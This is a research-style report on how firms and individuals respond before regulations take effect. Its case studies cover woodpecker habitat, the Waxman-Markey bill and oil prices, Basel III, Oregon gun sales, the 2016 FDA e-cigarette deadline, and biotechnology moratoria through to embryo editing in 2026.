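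The main weakness is that the areas with many woodpecker colonies were mostly in five Sandhills counties, so anything else that led owners there to cut sooner would produce the same pattern. The effect was also not statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted only colonies within five miles, where the risk to the owner should be greatest. They suggest that some owners this close to colonies were already under restrictions and could not cut.

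The evidence of intent is better here than in most statistical studies. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders told developers that the surest way to avoid problems with the Act was to keep their land unsuitable for protected species, which it called the "scorched earth" technique. In 1999, North Carolina landowners rushed to drain wetlands after state regulators proposed stricter rules. Within a few months they developed 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

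Lueck and Michael's woodpecker estimates should not be applied to later years. From 1992 the US Fish and Wildlife Service roughly halved the area that owners had to protect, and in 1995 it began offering safe harbour agreements that limited future restrictions. Lueck and Michael expected these changes to reduce early cutting but not end it. They could not say whether the Act had harmed the woodpecker overall, because the Act also protected trees where the birds already lived.

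### When the odds of a rule change

In theory, a firm should respond to a change in the chance of a rule even if the rule is never adopted. The Waxman-Markey bill, which the US Congress debated but never enacted, allowed an unusual test of this. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and cut them by 83 per cent by 2050.

During the debate, people could bet on the outcome through Intrade, an online prediction market. One contract paid a dollar if the United States established an emissions trading system by the end of 2010, so a price of 40 cents implied a 40 per cent chance. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) compared daily changes in this price with daily changes in the price of oil futures, which are contracts to buy oil at a set price on a later date. According to the green paradox, owners who expect to sell less oil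 in future will sell more now, which lowers the price.

Oil futures fell when the bill's chances improved. Norman and Schlenker estimate that raising the bill's chance of passing from zero to certainty would have lowered prices by 3.4 per cent, or 7.1 per cent based on only the 26 days with the biggest political news. Prices for delivery two years ahead fell at least as much as prices for the next month. This suggests that traders were revising their long-term expectations, because the effect of a temporary glut would have faded by then.

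The largest changes in the betting followed political events such as committee meetings that had been scheduled in advance, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that cheap oil made the bill easier for Congress to support. If traders had expected the bill to slow the economy and so reduce demand for oil, copper prices would probably have responded too, because copper normally responds to the stock market about as strongly as oil does. Neither copper nor aluminium prices responded to the bill.

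The effect on oil consumption is less certain than the effect on prices. Norman and Schlenker conclude that passing the bill would have raised current global oil consumption by 2 per cent. That matches the price fall if consumption rises by about 0.6 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in price, the figure they use to illustrate their theory. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 2 to 4 per cent. Nobody could observe the extra consumption because the bill did not pass, and its chances on the betting market never rose above 57 per cent. The estimate also depends on how many other countries traders expected to follow the United States.

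Norman and Schlenker found similar falls in oil prices after two court cases, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, that made future limits on emissions more likely. News about renewable energy policy had no significant effect, although Sinn had argued that support for alternatives to oil could also speed up extraction. Norman and Schlenker suggest that two effects cancelled out. Support for renewable energy may lower expected demand for oil, but it may also make stricter limits on fossil fuels seem less likely, since governments have often used it as a substitute for them.

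Norman and Schlenker report that Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) found a fall in the price of high-sulphur coal when the US Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power plants, was passed. A fall in price is the first step in the green paradox, but pollution would have risen before the limits took effect only if power plants had responded by burning more of that coal. They may have had little reason to do so, because demand for electricity limits how much fuel they need. The fall in price alone therefore doesn't show front-running.

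Gun buyers in Oregon also responded to the changing odds that a gun control measure would take effect. The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Researchers Asked What Oregon's Gun Control Measure 114 Actually Did* reports that the measure passed by fewer than 25,000 votes out of more than 1.9 million, so the result was uncertain beforehand. Bollman and colleagues found that demand rose only modestly before the vote, rose far more after it, and returned to near its old level once a court had blocked the measure.

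This sequence is unlikely to be a coincidence, since another cause would have had to appear and disappear at the same times. It is stronger evidence than the surge in gun production before the 1994 federal ban, for which Roth and Koper had only a rough comparison with other pistols. However, the response varied considerably between counties.

### Rules that made firms hold back

People sometimes respond to the same rule in two opposite ways. In Oregon State University's *Study finds a massive wave of gun purchases*, Bollman gives the example of smokers who expect a tax rise. They stockpile cigarettes to avoid the tax but also start to smoke less.

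*Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation* found that the banks that expected Basel III mostly held back. Chircop and Novotny-Farkas (2016) looked at one requirement in more detail. Basel III required the affected banks to count unrealised gains and losses on securities they might sell before maturity when calculating their capital, the financial cushion regulators require. A fall in the market price of these securities would therefore reduce a bank's capital even if it had not sold any.

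Share prices fell on news that made this requirement more likely, which suggests investors expected it to be costly. Affected banks then cut their holdings of the riskier securities relative to banks the requirement did not cover. This comparison group makes the study's design stronger than those of the truck and car studies, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The banks had little to gain from buying securities before the requirement took effect, because it would apply to all the securities they held, whenever they had bought them. A bank that stocked up early would only have had more to sell later. By selling early, a bank could also choose its timing instead of competing with other sellers just before the deadline.

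*Follow the Pipeline* tracks rulemaking by all US federal agencies since 1995 and uses a machine-learning algorithm to match each proposed rule with the companies it might affect. Companies that faced more proposals invested less in capital such as buildings and equipment. They also built up cash, spent more on lobbying, and had higher overheads and lower profits.

These effects came mainly from proposals that were more likely to become final, which suggests that companies were responding to the rules themselves rather than to general uncertainty. Small companies and those short of money responded most. A company with little spare cash can least afford to build something it may soon have to alter.

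However, this result is an average, and it could hide many cases of companies rushing to act before a rule. A company might launch an existing product early but postpone a new factory, and its capital investment would still fall. The average also combines proposed rules that exempt existing activity with ones that do not. Agencies may also propose more rules for industries already in trouble, which would invest less anyway.

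In the same data, US agencies proposed about 41,000 rules, and only two thirds became final. Those that did took two years on average.

A company that knows nothing else about a proposal could therefore start by assuming a two-in-three chance that it will be finalised. That is well above the 25 per cent at which the firm in the earlier worked example begins to hurry, and two years is enough time for many kinds of early launch. The company should then adjust that estimate for what it knows about the particular rule, because the average includes many routine proposals that nobody opposes. The chance is lower before an agency has proposed anything, and the figures do not apply to bills in Congress.

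### Lead time, exemptions and ease of moving

The table lists the main cases roughly in order of lead time. "Exempt" means people could keep the benefit of what they did before the rule applied.

| Case | Lead time | Earlier activity exempt? | Ease of moving the activity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon guns | 30 days after the vote | Yes | Very easy | Large rush, partly added |
| Atlantic tuna | 2 months | Yes | Easy in season | No clear rush |
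| Swedish cars | 7 months | Yes | Easy | Rush, mostly shifted |
| Phoenix Islands tuna | About 16 months | Yes | Easy | Large rise, cause disputed |
| US heavy trucks | At least several months | Yes | Easy | Rush, nearly all shifted |
| North Carolina timber | Open-ended | Yes | Easy once trees are saleable | Some owners cut early |
| Oil and Waxman-Markey | Years to decades | Yes | Slow | Lower prices, output not observed |
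| Banks and Basel III | Years | No | Easy | Reduced exposure |
| US proposals in general | 2 years on average | Varies | Hard for buildings and equipment | Less investment |

Exemptions are the best guide to whether people rush to act before a rule takes effect or cut back. Every clear rush happened where people could keep what they had bought, caught or cut. The banks could have bought securities as easily as Swedish drivers bought cars, but those purchases would not have been exempt, and the banks sold instead. These cases are few, though, and economists tend to study rules where they already suspect a rush. The Atlantic tuna boats also show that an exemption does not guarantee a rush.

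Lead time alone explains much less. Oregon buyers had the shortest notice and produced one of the largest surges, because a person can buy a gun much faster than a company can order a fleet of trucks. Comparing lead times makes more sense for similar products. Chen and colleagues think shorter notice probably explains why D'Haultfœuille and colleagues (2014) found a shorter-lived rush before a French car scheme much like Sweden's.

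More notice may also stop making a difference once people have enough time to act. In Sweden, much of the surge came in the last two months before the reform. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who had planned to buy later in 2018 did not want to replace their cars any sooner than they had to. A factory takes years to build, so the useful amount of notice would be much longer.

A slump seems more likely to follow when purchases are easy to move to an earlier date. Truck and car buyers were going to buy anyway, so they could easily buy earlier and then stay out of the market. The Oregon gun buyers could also move their purchases easily, but no matching slump followed, probably because a household replaces its car but can keep adding guns. The prediction that rules mostly shift the timing of easily moved activity therefore holds best for things that people buy one at a time and replace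 on a schedule.

### What carries over to software

Exemptions should have the same effect on software. If a law treats products released before a certain date more leniently, a developer has the same reason to hurry as a Swedish car buyer. The dealers registered cars before the deadline and found buyers later. A software company could similarly release a basic version before the cut-off date and add most of the features afterwards. How well this worked would depend on whether the law treated the updated version as a new product.

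The slump after the deadline probably does not carry over to software, because a company can keep selling software it released early, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. An early release could therefore add far more activity than the tenth or so that Chen and colleagues estimate for Swedish cars. For the same reason, a researcher could not use the size of the slump to work out how much of the rush would otherwise have happened later.

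Regulators can order a company to change or withdraw a program that runs on its own servers, whereas they cannot restore a forest that has been cut down. Developers who expect such orders are in a position more like the banks', and releasing early gains them less. The incentive to hurry is stronger for software that users download, because it is harder to recall.

Another difference is that a program released several months early may be unfinished, while a truck bought in December works as well as one bought in January. Most people in these studies were deciding when to buy or use a finished product, so their behaviour is a better guide to how software customers would respond to a coming restriction than to how developers would.

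Software also depends on data centres, which are expensive and slow to build. For these, the fall in capital investment reported in *Follow the Pipeline* may be a better guide than the rush to buy cars. An expected rule could reasonably lead a company to release a product early but delay building a data centre.

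## E-cigarettes launched before the 2016 US approval rule

In May 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave e-cigarette and cigar makers about 90 days to put new products on sale before they would need its approval. Many hurried, and several told reporters they did so because of the deadline. Filings from a later antitrust case also show how much a product that had met the deadline was worth to a company that needed one.

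### Two cut-off dates

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA authority over cigarettes and a few other tobacco products, and allowed it to add others by issuing a rule. The Act exempts products that were on the US market on 15 February 2007 from approval, but requires it for newer products and modified versions of old ones.

The FDA first tried to regulate e-cigarettes as drugs and medical devices, but a federal appeals court rejected this in 2010. In April 2014 the agency proposed to regulate them as tobacco products instead, according to Altria and Juul Labs' *Corrected Post-Trial Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2021). It announced the final rule on 5 May 2016, effective 8 August. Companies therefore had more than two years' notice that a rule was likely, but only three months' notice of its effective date.

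Hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale in February 2007, though the FDA (2016) mentioned one in the published rule that might have been. Immediate enforcement would have made almost every e-cigarette illegal to sell on 8 August, so the agency said it would delay enforcement for products already on the market that day. Their makers had 12 to 24 months to apply, depending on the type of application, and the FDA allowed another 12 months for its review. Most e-cigarettes needed the type with the 24-month deadline, so they could stay on sale without approval for up to three years. Products launched after 8 August needed approval before they could be sold.

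The 2007 date set by Congress had already passed, so only the August 2016 date gave companies a reason to hurry. The FDA created that date through its enforcement decision.

The FDA's 2014 proposal would have let products stay on sale indefinitely while the agency reviewed them. In a joint comment, 24 health and medical organisations objected that this would prolong the public's exposure to addictive products and let companies market them in ways that appealed to young people. The FDA responded by limiting the review period to 12 months, but it still gave manufacturers time to apply for products on sale by August 2016.

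### Why a small shipment was enough

Ericksen (2016), writing for a convenience-store trade magazine, reported that an application for one e-cigarette product would cost $330,000 by the FDA's estimate and up to $10 million by the industry's. A company that launched its product by the deadline could sell it for two years before having to apply. Suppose a product would earn $200,000 a year. A company that launched it in time could earn $400,000 by August 2018 and then withdraw it without ever applying. A company that launched a day late would have to spend at least $330,000 on an application and wait for a decision, with no income from the product and no guarantee of approval.

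Companies also had some hope of a permanent exemption. The law firm Venable (2016) noted that an amendment to change the 2007 date was pending in Congress. If Congress had moved that date to August 2016, products launched in the rush might never have needed approval.

Qualifying took little effort because the rule did not appear to set a minimum quantity. halfwheel's *5 Takeaways From FDA's Decision to Regulate Cigars* (2016) pointed this out in the week of the announcement and predicted that a product would probably qualify if it reached a single shop by the deadline. In terms of the earlier decision rule, regulation and lenient treatment were both likely, and hurrying could require shipping as little as a few boxes.

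### What companies did in the 90 days

Reuters' *Why E-Cigarette Makers Just Launched a Flood of New Products* (2016) quotes the founder of an e-cigarette forum as saying there were "scores" of new products. Many companies met the deadline with only limited shipments and prototypes. Some products were refreshed versions of existing brands, while others were new designs, such as devices that took capsules of flavoured nicotine. Mistic, a small manufacturer, had planned to launch a capsule device sometime in 2016, and its staff worked 14-hour days to finish it in time.

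The rule also covered cigars. The president of the cigar maker J.C. Newman told Reuters that his company had tried to do in 90 days what it usually does in three years. A Wall Street Journal article quoted in Econlib's *Working Around* (2016) reported hundreds of new cigars, some with rough labels, and an executive who had his daughters cut out the paper bands.

Many cigar makers sent new lines to a few shops just to meet the requirement and planned to release them nationally later, according to Minato (2016). Customers found unannounced cigars on the shelves. Cigar Coop's *Editor's Corner Volume 5 Number 10* (2016) called these "stealth products" and noted that companies had sold, invoiced and shipped all of them before 8 August.

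Large tobacco companies had less reason to rush, because they could afford the applications and many smaller competitors could not. Reuters reported that Altria, which owns the largest US cigarette maker, launched new flavours, while Reynolds American, which made the best-selling Vuse e-cigarette, launched nothing that summer. However, Ericksen and CSP Daily News' *Deeming 'Freeze Date' Passes* both reported that Reynolds had released new Vuse products before the deadline. Some of these may have appeared before the summer, or Reuters may not have counted new flavours. The large companies seem to have held back on new devices while still releasing new versions of existing brands.

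There is unusually strong evidence that companies timed launches to beat the deadline. Executives named it as their reason, and a company has little other reason to ship a prototype to a handful of shops. It is harder to say how many more products launched than would have without the deadline, because no full count is known. A lawyer for several e-cigarette companies told Reuters he would be surprised if any other period had seen so many launches. Cigar Coop's *Cigar Industry Report* (2016) described a scramble "like never seen before" in late July, but that was the week before the industry's trade show, when companies would have launched some products anyway.

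Sales figures are inconclusive. Ericksen reported that spending on e-cigarettes in the four weeks to 13 August was 16 per cent higher than a year earlier. Products that had reached only a few shops could not account for much of this increase, and discounts probably contributed more. The price of Altria's MarkTen XL, for example, fell by 16.8 per cent. The head of one trade association said that companies with no plans to comply were dumping their stock, although they could legally have kept selling the same products for two more years.

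Some retailers waited for the expected rule. Maverik, a chain of 285 convenience stores, held off on adding vaping products until it knew what the FDA would do. In a July survey, more than two thirds of retailers worried that manufacturers would refuse to take back unsold stock.

Part of the rush was work that companies would otherwise have done later, since Mistic would have launched its device later in the year and J.C. Newman brought forward work that it normally spreads over three years. Products that companies shipped only to meet the deadline are more likely to have been additional releases, because some of them might never have reached the market otherwise.

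### Buying a place before the deadline

By 2017 customers were moving from e-cigarettes shaped like cigarettes to larger, more powerful ones that used pods. Altria had no pod product, and the rule prevented it from launching a new one without approval. It therefore searched for a product that had been on sale by the deadline, which Altria (2020) calls having "8/8/16 status".

In October 2017 Altria's subsidiaries paid $500,000 to license an e-cigarette launched before the 2016 rule from Smoore, a Chinese manufacturer. They began selling it four months later as MarkTen Elite. The product did badly. It lacked nicotine salts, which make vaping feel more like smoking, and adding them would have made it a new product that needed approval. Altria withdrew Elite in October 2018. Two months later it paid $12.8 billion for 35 per cent of Juul Labs, whose JUUL pod contained nicotine salts and had been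 on the market before the deadline. The difference in price suggests that meeting the deadline was worth little without a product people wanted.

These details come from Altria's defence after the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, tried to undo the investment. Altria had an interest in making its own products look weak and the FDA's rule look strict. The *Post-Trial Brief of Respondents Altria Group, Inc. and Juul Labs, Inc* (2021) quotes Altria's general counsel as saying that the rule "froze" the market. But the rule did restrict changes to products, which made rushing out an unfinished one less attractive.

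Token shipments also made the deadline harder to enforce, because it was hard for outsiders to tell a product that reached a few shops in 2016 and the whole country in 2018 from one launched illegally in 2018. In August 2018 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups complained that companies were introducing products similar to JUUL without approval, including MarkTen Elite.

The FDA also received complaints that Reynolds had first sold its Vuse Alto pod after the deadline, and asked the company about it. In October 2018 the FDA sent letters to 21 companies about more than 40 products. According to the National Law Review, the companies had 30 days to provide documents showing that each product was on sale on 8 August 2016 and had not changed since.

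### Youth vaping and the moving deadline

US e-cigarette sales grew quickly after the rule took effect. The American Cancer Society reports that, in the shops it tracked, monthly sales of fruit flavours rose from $10.2 million (12.9 per cent of the total) in January 2017 to $96.5 million (33.3 per cent) in October 2018. Total monthly sales in those shops therefore rose from about $79 million to $290 million. JUUL was the leading brand by 2018, and Stanford University notes that its use among young people was particularly high. In September 2018 the head of the FDA wrote to Altria, Juul Labs and three other companies about an "epidemic rate of increase in youth use".

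Juul Labs launched JUUL in 2015, before the 90-day rush. The launch came after the FDA's 2014 proposal, but there is no clear evidence that the company timed it to beat a rule. JUUL benefited from the FDA's decision to let existing products stay on the market, which also protected it from new competitors. Youth vaping is therefore better evidence of the risks of treating existing products leniently than of the risks of front-running.

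The FDA made that treatment more generous in 2017 by postponing the August 2018 application deadline as part of a new tobacco strategy. A court later ordered an earlier deadline than the postponed one, which CSP Daily News' *Juul Suspends Sale of All Flavored Pods* reported as May 2020. The final deadline was 9 September 2020.

The postponement cannot explain most of JUUL's early growth. Even under the original schedule, Juul Labs could have sold JUUL without approval until August 2018, and for another year if it had applied by then. The postponement may have mattered more after August 2018. Juul Labs was still working on its application after Altria invested in December 2018, and the two companies say that Altria's help allowed it to apply on time. Without the postponement, Juul Labs might have missed the original deadline and had to stop selling JUUL.

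Under the original policy, companies could sell products launched during the rush for two years without applying. The later deadline extended this to just over four years, so companies that never intended to apply got about twice the selling time they could have expected. After the deadline, the FDA warned ten companies that were still selling e-liquids without having applied.

Companies that did apply often waited much longer for a decision. As of August 2021, two years after the original policy would have removed unapproved products from the market, the FDA had not approved any e-cigarettes. By October 2023 it had received applications covering more than 26 million products. That number is a poor measure of the size of the 2016 rush, because companies could apply separately for every variety of a product and for products they had developed later.

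### Synthetic nicotine and the position in 2026

The 2016 rule used a legal definition that covered only products made or derived from tobacco. Some companies avoided the rule by switching to synthetic nicotine made in a laboratory. They could then launch new products without approval, even if they had sold nothing in 2016. This was regulatory arbitrage rather than front-running, because the companies changed an ingredient to escape an existing rule. Congress closed the gap in 2022 by giving the FDA authority over nicotine from any source.

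Some products that were on the market during the grace period eventually won approval. The FDA refused six flavoured versions of Vuse Alto in October 2023 but authorised its tobacco-flavoured pods the following July (FDA, 2024). In May 2026 it authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, mango and blueberry products made by Glas, according to Octagon AI's *What flavors will JUUL relaunch?*, which cites the Associated Press. JUUL was still on sale in the United States, but only in tobacco and menthol flavours.

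Companies have also continued to test the approval requirement. In September 2025, the American Lung Association's *Tobacco Partners Letter on Marketing of Unauthorized New Tobacco Products* (2025) objected to Vuse One, an unauthorised Reynolds e-cigarette, and noted that a pending application does not make sales legal.

Nobody has published the profits from the products launched in the summer of 2016, so how often rushing to launch was profitable is unknown. It probably was for companies that already had a finished product and only needed to send a few boxes to a shop, because this cost little and the right to sell lasted for years. It was less likely to be profitable for companies that spent heavily to finish a device in time, because they could not easily improve it afterwards and still faced an expensive application.

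## Biotechnology before moratoria and approval requirements

The e-cigarette makers had a published deadline, and regulators treated products already on sale by then leniently. Biologists have more often faced moratoria, which pause a type of research while people decide whether and how it should continue. Biotechnology offers few clear examples of scientists rushing to finish an experiment before a moratorium, although seeing one coming could give them a reason to.

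### Recombinant DNA and the insulin race

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. Some worried that altered bacteria might spread harmful genes. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan, 1997), a history written for a US bioethics commission, describes how they responded. The journal *Science* published a letter raising the issue in September 1973. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biologist Paul Berg asked scientists to pause certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks.

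The committee invited 150 people, including 16 reporters, to a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975. On the day the meeting ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, adopted its draft statement as interim rules. The NIH issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

Researchers therefore could have rushed their work in the roughly ten months between the letter and the pause. Cook-Deegan does not describe anyone doing so, and he knows of no violations during the pause. But the technique was so new that few laboratories could have used it in time, which makes this only weak evidence that scientists will not rush.

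The NIH guidelines applied to federally funded research, but Cook-Deegan reports that private companies followed them voluntarily. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) reports that work on human insulin, the first commercial health care product made with recombinant DNA, started before there were any federal guidelines for large-scale or commercial projects. Genentech, the first to make human insulin this way, was a small company with no income (*Sources of Medical Technology*, 1995). It had good reason to hurry whatever the government was planning, so the early start doesn't show that it was trying to get ahead of guidelines.

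By March 1977 most people involved expected Congress to pass a law. Two bills had already been introduced, and another fourteen followed over the next few years. Meanwhile, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was racing groups at Harvard and the City of Hope Hospital to clone the rat insulin gene.

To clone a gene, the team inserted it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. The guidelines allowed only plasmids that the NIH director had certified. In January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved a new one, pBR322, but wanted more safety data before certification. A scientist at the committee's meeting phoned the news to a UCSF laboratory, whose members told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently thought approval meant he could start. A colleague working on a growth hormone gene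 made the same mistake.

The rest of the story took about five months:

- **4 February:** Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting that pBR322 was not certified.
- **2 March:** He confirmed that he had cloned the insulin gene, the first gene that anyone had cloned from a mammal.
- **19 March:** He destroyed the bacteria containing it.
- **18 April:** The NIH certified a different plasmid, which Ullrich then used to clone the gene again.
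- **23 May:** The university announced the result without mentioning the first attempt.
- **7 July:** The NIH certified pBR322, which turned out to be safer than the plasmid Ullrich had used the second time.

*Science* revealed the breach that September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the team had worked so fast, since a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. In a later patent case, the drug company Eli Lilly argued that the UCSF researchers had knowingly used the uncertified plasmid. In 1995 a federal judge questioned the findings of the original investigations, and the university appealed.

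This case meets only the first of the four tests. Scientists expected a law, though its scope was uncertain. The UCSF team was competing with rivals, and none of the evidence suggests it was trying to finish before Congress acted. If anything, the rules slowed the team down. William Rutter, one of the laboratory directors, said his scientists had delayed their experiments while waiting for the NIH to certify a better plasmid. Using pBR322 early did not benefit the team, because Ullrich had to repeat the work and the university faced Senate hearings.

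The breach could also have led to a stricter law. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have acted differently if the news had come out in the spring of 1977, when support for legislation was strongest. By the autumn, scientists increasingly agreed that the risk of accidents was low, and Congress never passed any of the bills.

### Embryonic stem cells in 2001

To obtain embryonic stem cells, scientists destroy an embryo and grow its cells into a line that keeps dividing in the laboratory. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the government would fund research only on lines that already existed. According to NIH (2001), a line qualified only if scientists had begun deriving it before 9 p.m. Eastern time that day. The cut-off came without warning, so lines started in response to the announcement were ineligible for funding.

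Scientists knew that a decision was coming. California Healthline's *Bush OKs Partial Federal Funding for Stem Cell Research* reports that the NIH had planned to fund work on cells from surplus fertility-clinic embryos, and that Bush suspended the plan for review soon after taking office. A laboratory could have made extra lines during the review in case Bush limited funding to existing ones. This would have been a gamble, because he might have refused to fund any lines or allowed funding for new ones too. There is no evidence that any laboratory did this.

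The official count of eligible lines rose after the announcement, but this was not evidence of a rush. The White House's *Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2001) put the count at more than 60. The NIH then raised its list from 64 to 72, partly because a Wisconsin foundation had grown more colonies from cells it already had, according to Relias Media's *NIH pushes back stem-cell funding awards to next year*. By July 2002 the total was 78, but Johnson (2002), in *Stem Cell Research*, estimated that scientists had fully characterised perhaps only a third of them. Sixteen of the 78 later failed to grow into usable lines.

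Federally funded scientists could use their grants to study only the existing lines, which gave those lines an advantage. Their owners had shipped more than 400 samples by February 2004. But the owners had made the lines before anyone knew the terms, so the shipments show only that an exemption was valuable. Privately funded laboratories could still make new lines under the limit, so they had little reason to hurry.

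### Genetically modified alfalfa and sugar beet

Monsanto developed varieties of alfalfa and sugar beet that survive its weedkiller, Roundup. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, deregulated both crops, so farmers could plant them freely. Opponents sued, and courts ruled that APHIS should first have prepared an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of a decision's likely effects.

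In the alfalfa case, the court cancelled the deregulation and halted planting. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court then held that the ban was too broad and that the lower court should have considered partial deregulation. APHIS finished its study in December 2010 and fully deregulated the crop the next month. Courts later rejected challenges to that decision.

By the time a court cancelled the approval of modified sugar beets, they were so widely grown that the ruling could cause much more disruption. They had spread to about 95 per cent of US sugar beet cropland in five years, according to Food Safety News (2010). The industry group BIO said the whole sugar beet crop covered more than a million acres and supplied nearly half of the country's sugar.

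On 13 August 2010 Judge Jeffrey White cancelled the approval but exempted beets that farmers had planted by that day. He did this to avoid destroying crops, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2010). He had refused to accept Monsanto's financial losses as a reason to leave the approval in place. Wide adoption therefore protected the beets already planted, but not Monsanto's right to keep selling seed.

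The next dispute was over beets grown for seed. In late 2010 the judge ordered farmers to uproot some of them, according to Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *USDA approves GE sugar beets*. An appeals court sided with Monsanto and the department in February 2011, and the Los Angeles Times' *Court sides with USDA, Monsanto over cultivation of genetically modified sugar beet* (2011) reported that the ruling could make the seed available for planting in 2012.

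That same month APHIS partially deregulated the beets, so farmers could plant them in 2011 under certain conditions. APHIS's *National Environmental Policy Act Decision* lists minimising disruption to sugar beet production as one aim of the conditions. This is the clearest sign that the crop's wide adoption shaped the remedy, since a ban would have caused little disruption if only 5 per cent of growers had switched. Opponents sued again, and Earthjustice's *Farmers and Conservationists Challenge Latest Federal Approval of Genetically Engineered Sugar Beets*, written on their behalf, accused the department of defying the earlier ruling.

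The crop's share was only one influence. The Supreme Court's alfalfa decision had already discouraged broad bans before Judge White issued his order, and regulators eventually fully deregulated alfalfa too.

Neither crop is an example of front-running, because both had government approval when farmers planted them. Nothing suggests that Monsanto or the farmers hurried because they expected a court to intervene. Farmers who planted beets in spring 2010 may have known about the lawsuit, but they would have needed to plant a crop that year anyway. Growers still benefited from adopting early, since they kept their 2010 crop and could plant again in 2011. The sugar beet case shows that lock-in can happen even when no one is trying to act before a rule arrives.

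### Stem cell clinics from 2017 to 2021

Thousands of US clinics sell what they describe as stem cell treatments, often for pain, without convincing evidence that they work. Many of these products need FDA approval. In November 2017 the agency announced three years of relaxed enforcement, to give clinics time to find out whether their products needed approval and, if so, to apply for it. It later extended the period to 31 May 2021 because of the pandemic.

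The industry grew rapidly around this time. Turner (2021), in *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, compared two surveys of businesses advertising these treatments online:

| | 2016 | March 2021 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 351 | 1,480 | 4.2 times |
| Clinics | 570 | 2,754 | 4.8 times |

Turner acknowledges that part of the increase comes from the later survey's use of more search terms and methods. But many of the businesses had announced their openings or said that they were adding stem cells to their existing services, so much of the growth was probably real. The first survey also took place at least ten months before the FDA relaxed enforcement in November 2017, and nobody can tell from only two counts how many clinics opened before then.

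Turner suggests that many businesses entered because they realised they were unlikely to face penalties. A consumer newsletter page under his name, published by Bottom Line, goes further, stating that many "rushed to enter the marketplace before the regulations kicked in". The incentives differed from those in the e-cigarette rush, despite the similar description. A stem cell clinic did not have to open by a cut-off date to benefit from the FDA's leniency. It could open at any time before June 2021 and benefit until then, but opening early did not earn it an exemption afterwards.

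The law also already required approval, so clinics that sold unapproved products were relying on weak enforcement. Turner found that most of the businesses were still selling stem cells after the deadline and that new ones kept appearing. If clinics had been opening to beat the deadline, new openings should have fallen sharply once it passed.

Two federal laws may also have contributed. Progress Educational Trust's *Unproven stem cell treatment industry in the USA* notes that the laws, passed in 2016 and 2018, aimed to give patients more access to experimental treatments.

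Opening a clinic was attractive because the FDA had announced that it would be lenient and had set no cut-off date for new entrants. Among the 56 businesses that published prices, the median was $4,000, so a clinic treating one patient a week at that price would take in about $208,000 a year. Turner doesn't report the clinics' profits, but the risk of a serious penalty was small. During the relaxed period the FDA won a court order against one company, sought another against a group of defendants, sent 38 warning or "untitled" letters, and wrote to 400 other businesses to tell them that it had seen their advertising.

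### Embryo editing in 2025 and 2026

Scientists can try to correct a disease-causing gene in an embryo before starting a pregnancy. The child would pass the change on to any descendants, so mistakes could be hard to undo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. For about a decade, Congress has used a clause in each year's spending bill to stop the FDA from considering studies of this kind. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that this effectively makes it illegal in the United States to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

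In May 2025, three scientific and industry societies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call in November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about companies planning to edit embryos. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt also argued for at least ten years without embryo editing, in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

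Several companies were instead moving toward editing human embryos. Cathy Tie, co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, told NPR (2025) that "the timing is right for having this conversation". Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can be safe. In *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes the practice, cites a Bloomberg report that Bootstrap Bio might start human trials in Honduras.

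People in the field disagree widely about how soon anyone could start:

| Source | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream | June 2025 | 12 to 24 months to do it abroad, with enough funding |
| Bootstrap Bio, according to Bloomberg | 2025 | Possible human trials in 2026 or 2027 |
| Paula Amato, who later became an adviser to Preventive | June 2025 | Ready for clinical use in three to five years |
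| The three societies | May 2025 | Much more than a decade to understand the risks |

None of these companies is known to have cited the proposed moratorium as a reason to hurry, and some hoped that US law would become looser. NPR reported that some observers thought the Trump administration might relax the rules, and Manhattan Genomics said it was campaigning to revise the spending clause. This is closer to regulatory entrepreneurship than to front-running, because a company that expects looser rules has a reason to prepare but may gain by waiting to launch.

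According to a reporter interviewed by KQED, Preventive has also considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Going abroad would make sense even without a proposed moratorium, because the US restriction already exists.

Better technology is another likely reason the companies appeared when they did. Newer editing methods can change DNA without cutting through both strands, which reduces errors. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who left academic research to help start a biotechnology company, told Undark that he had seen no commercial interest in his six years in the field until several companies appeared in 2025.

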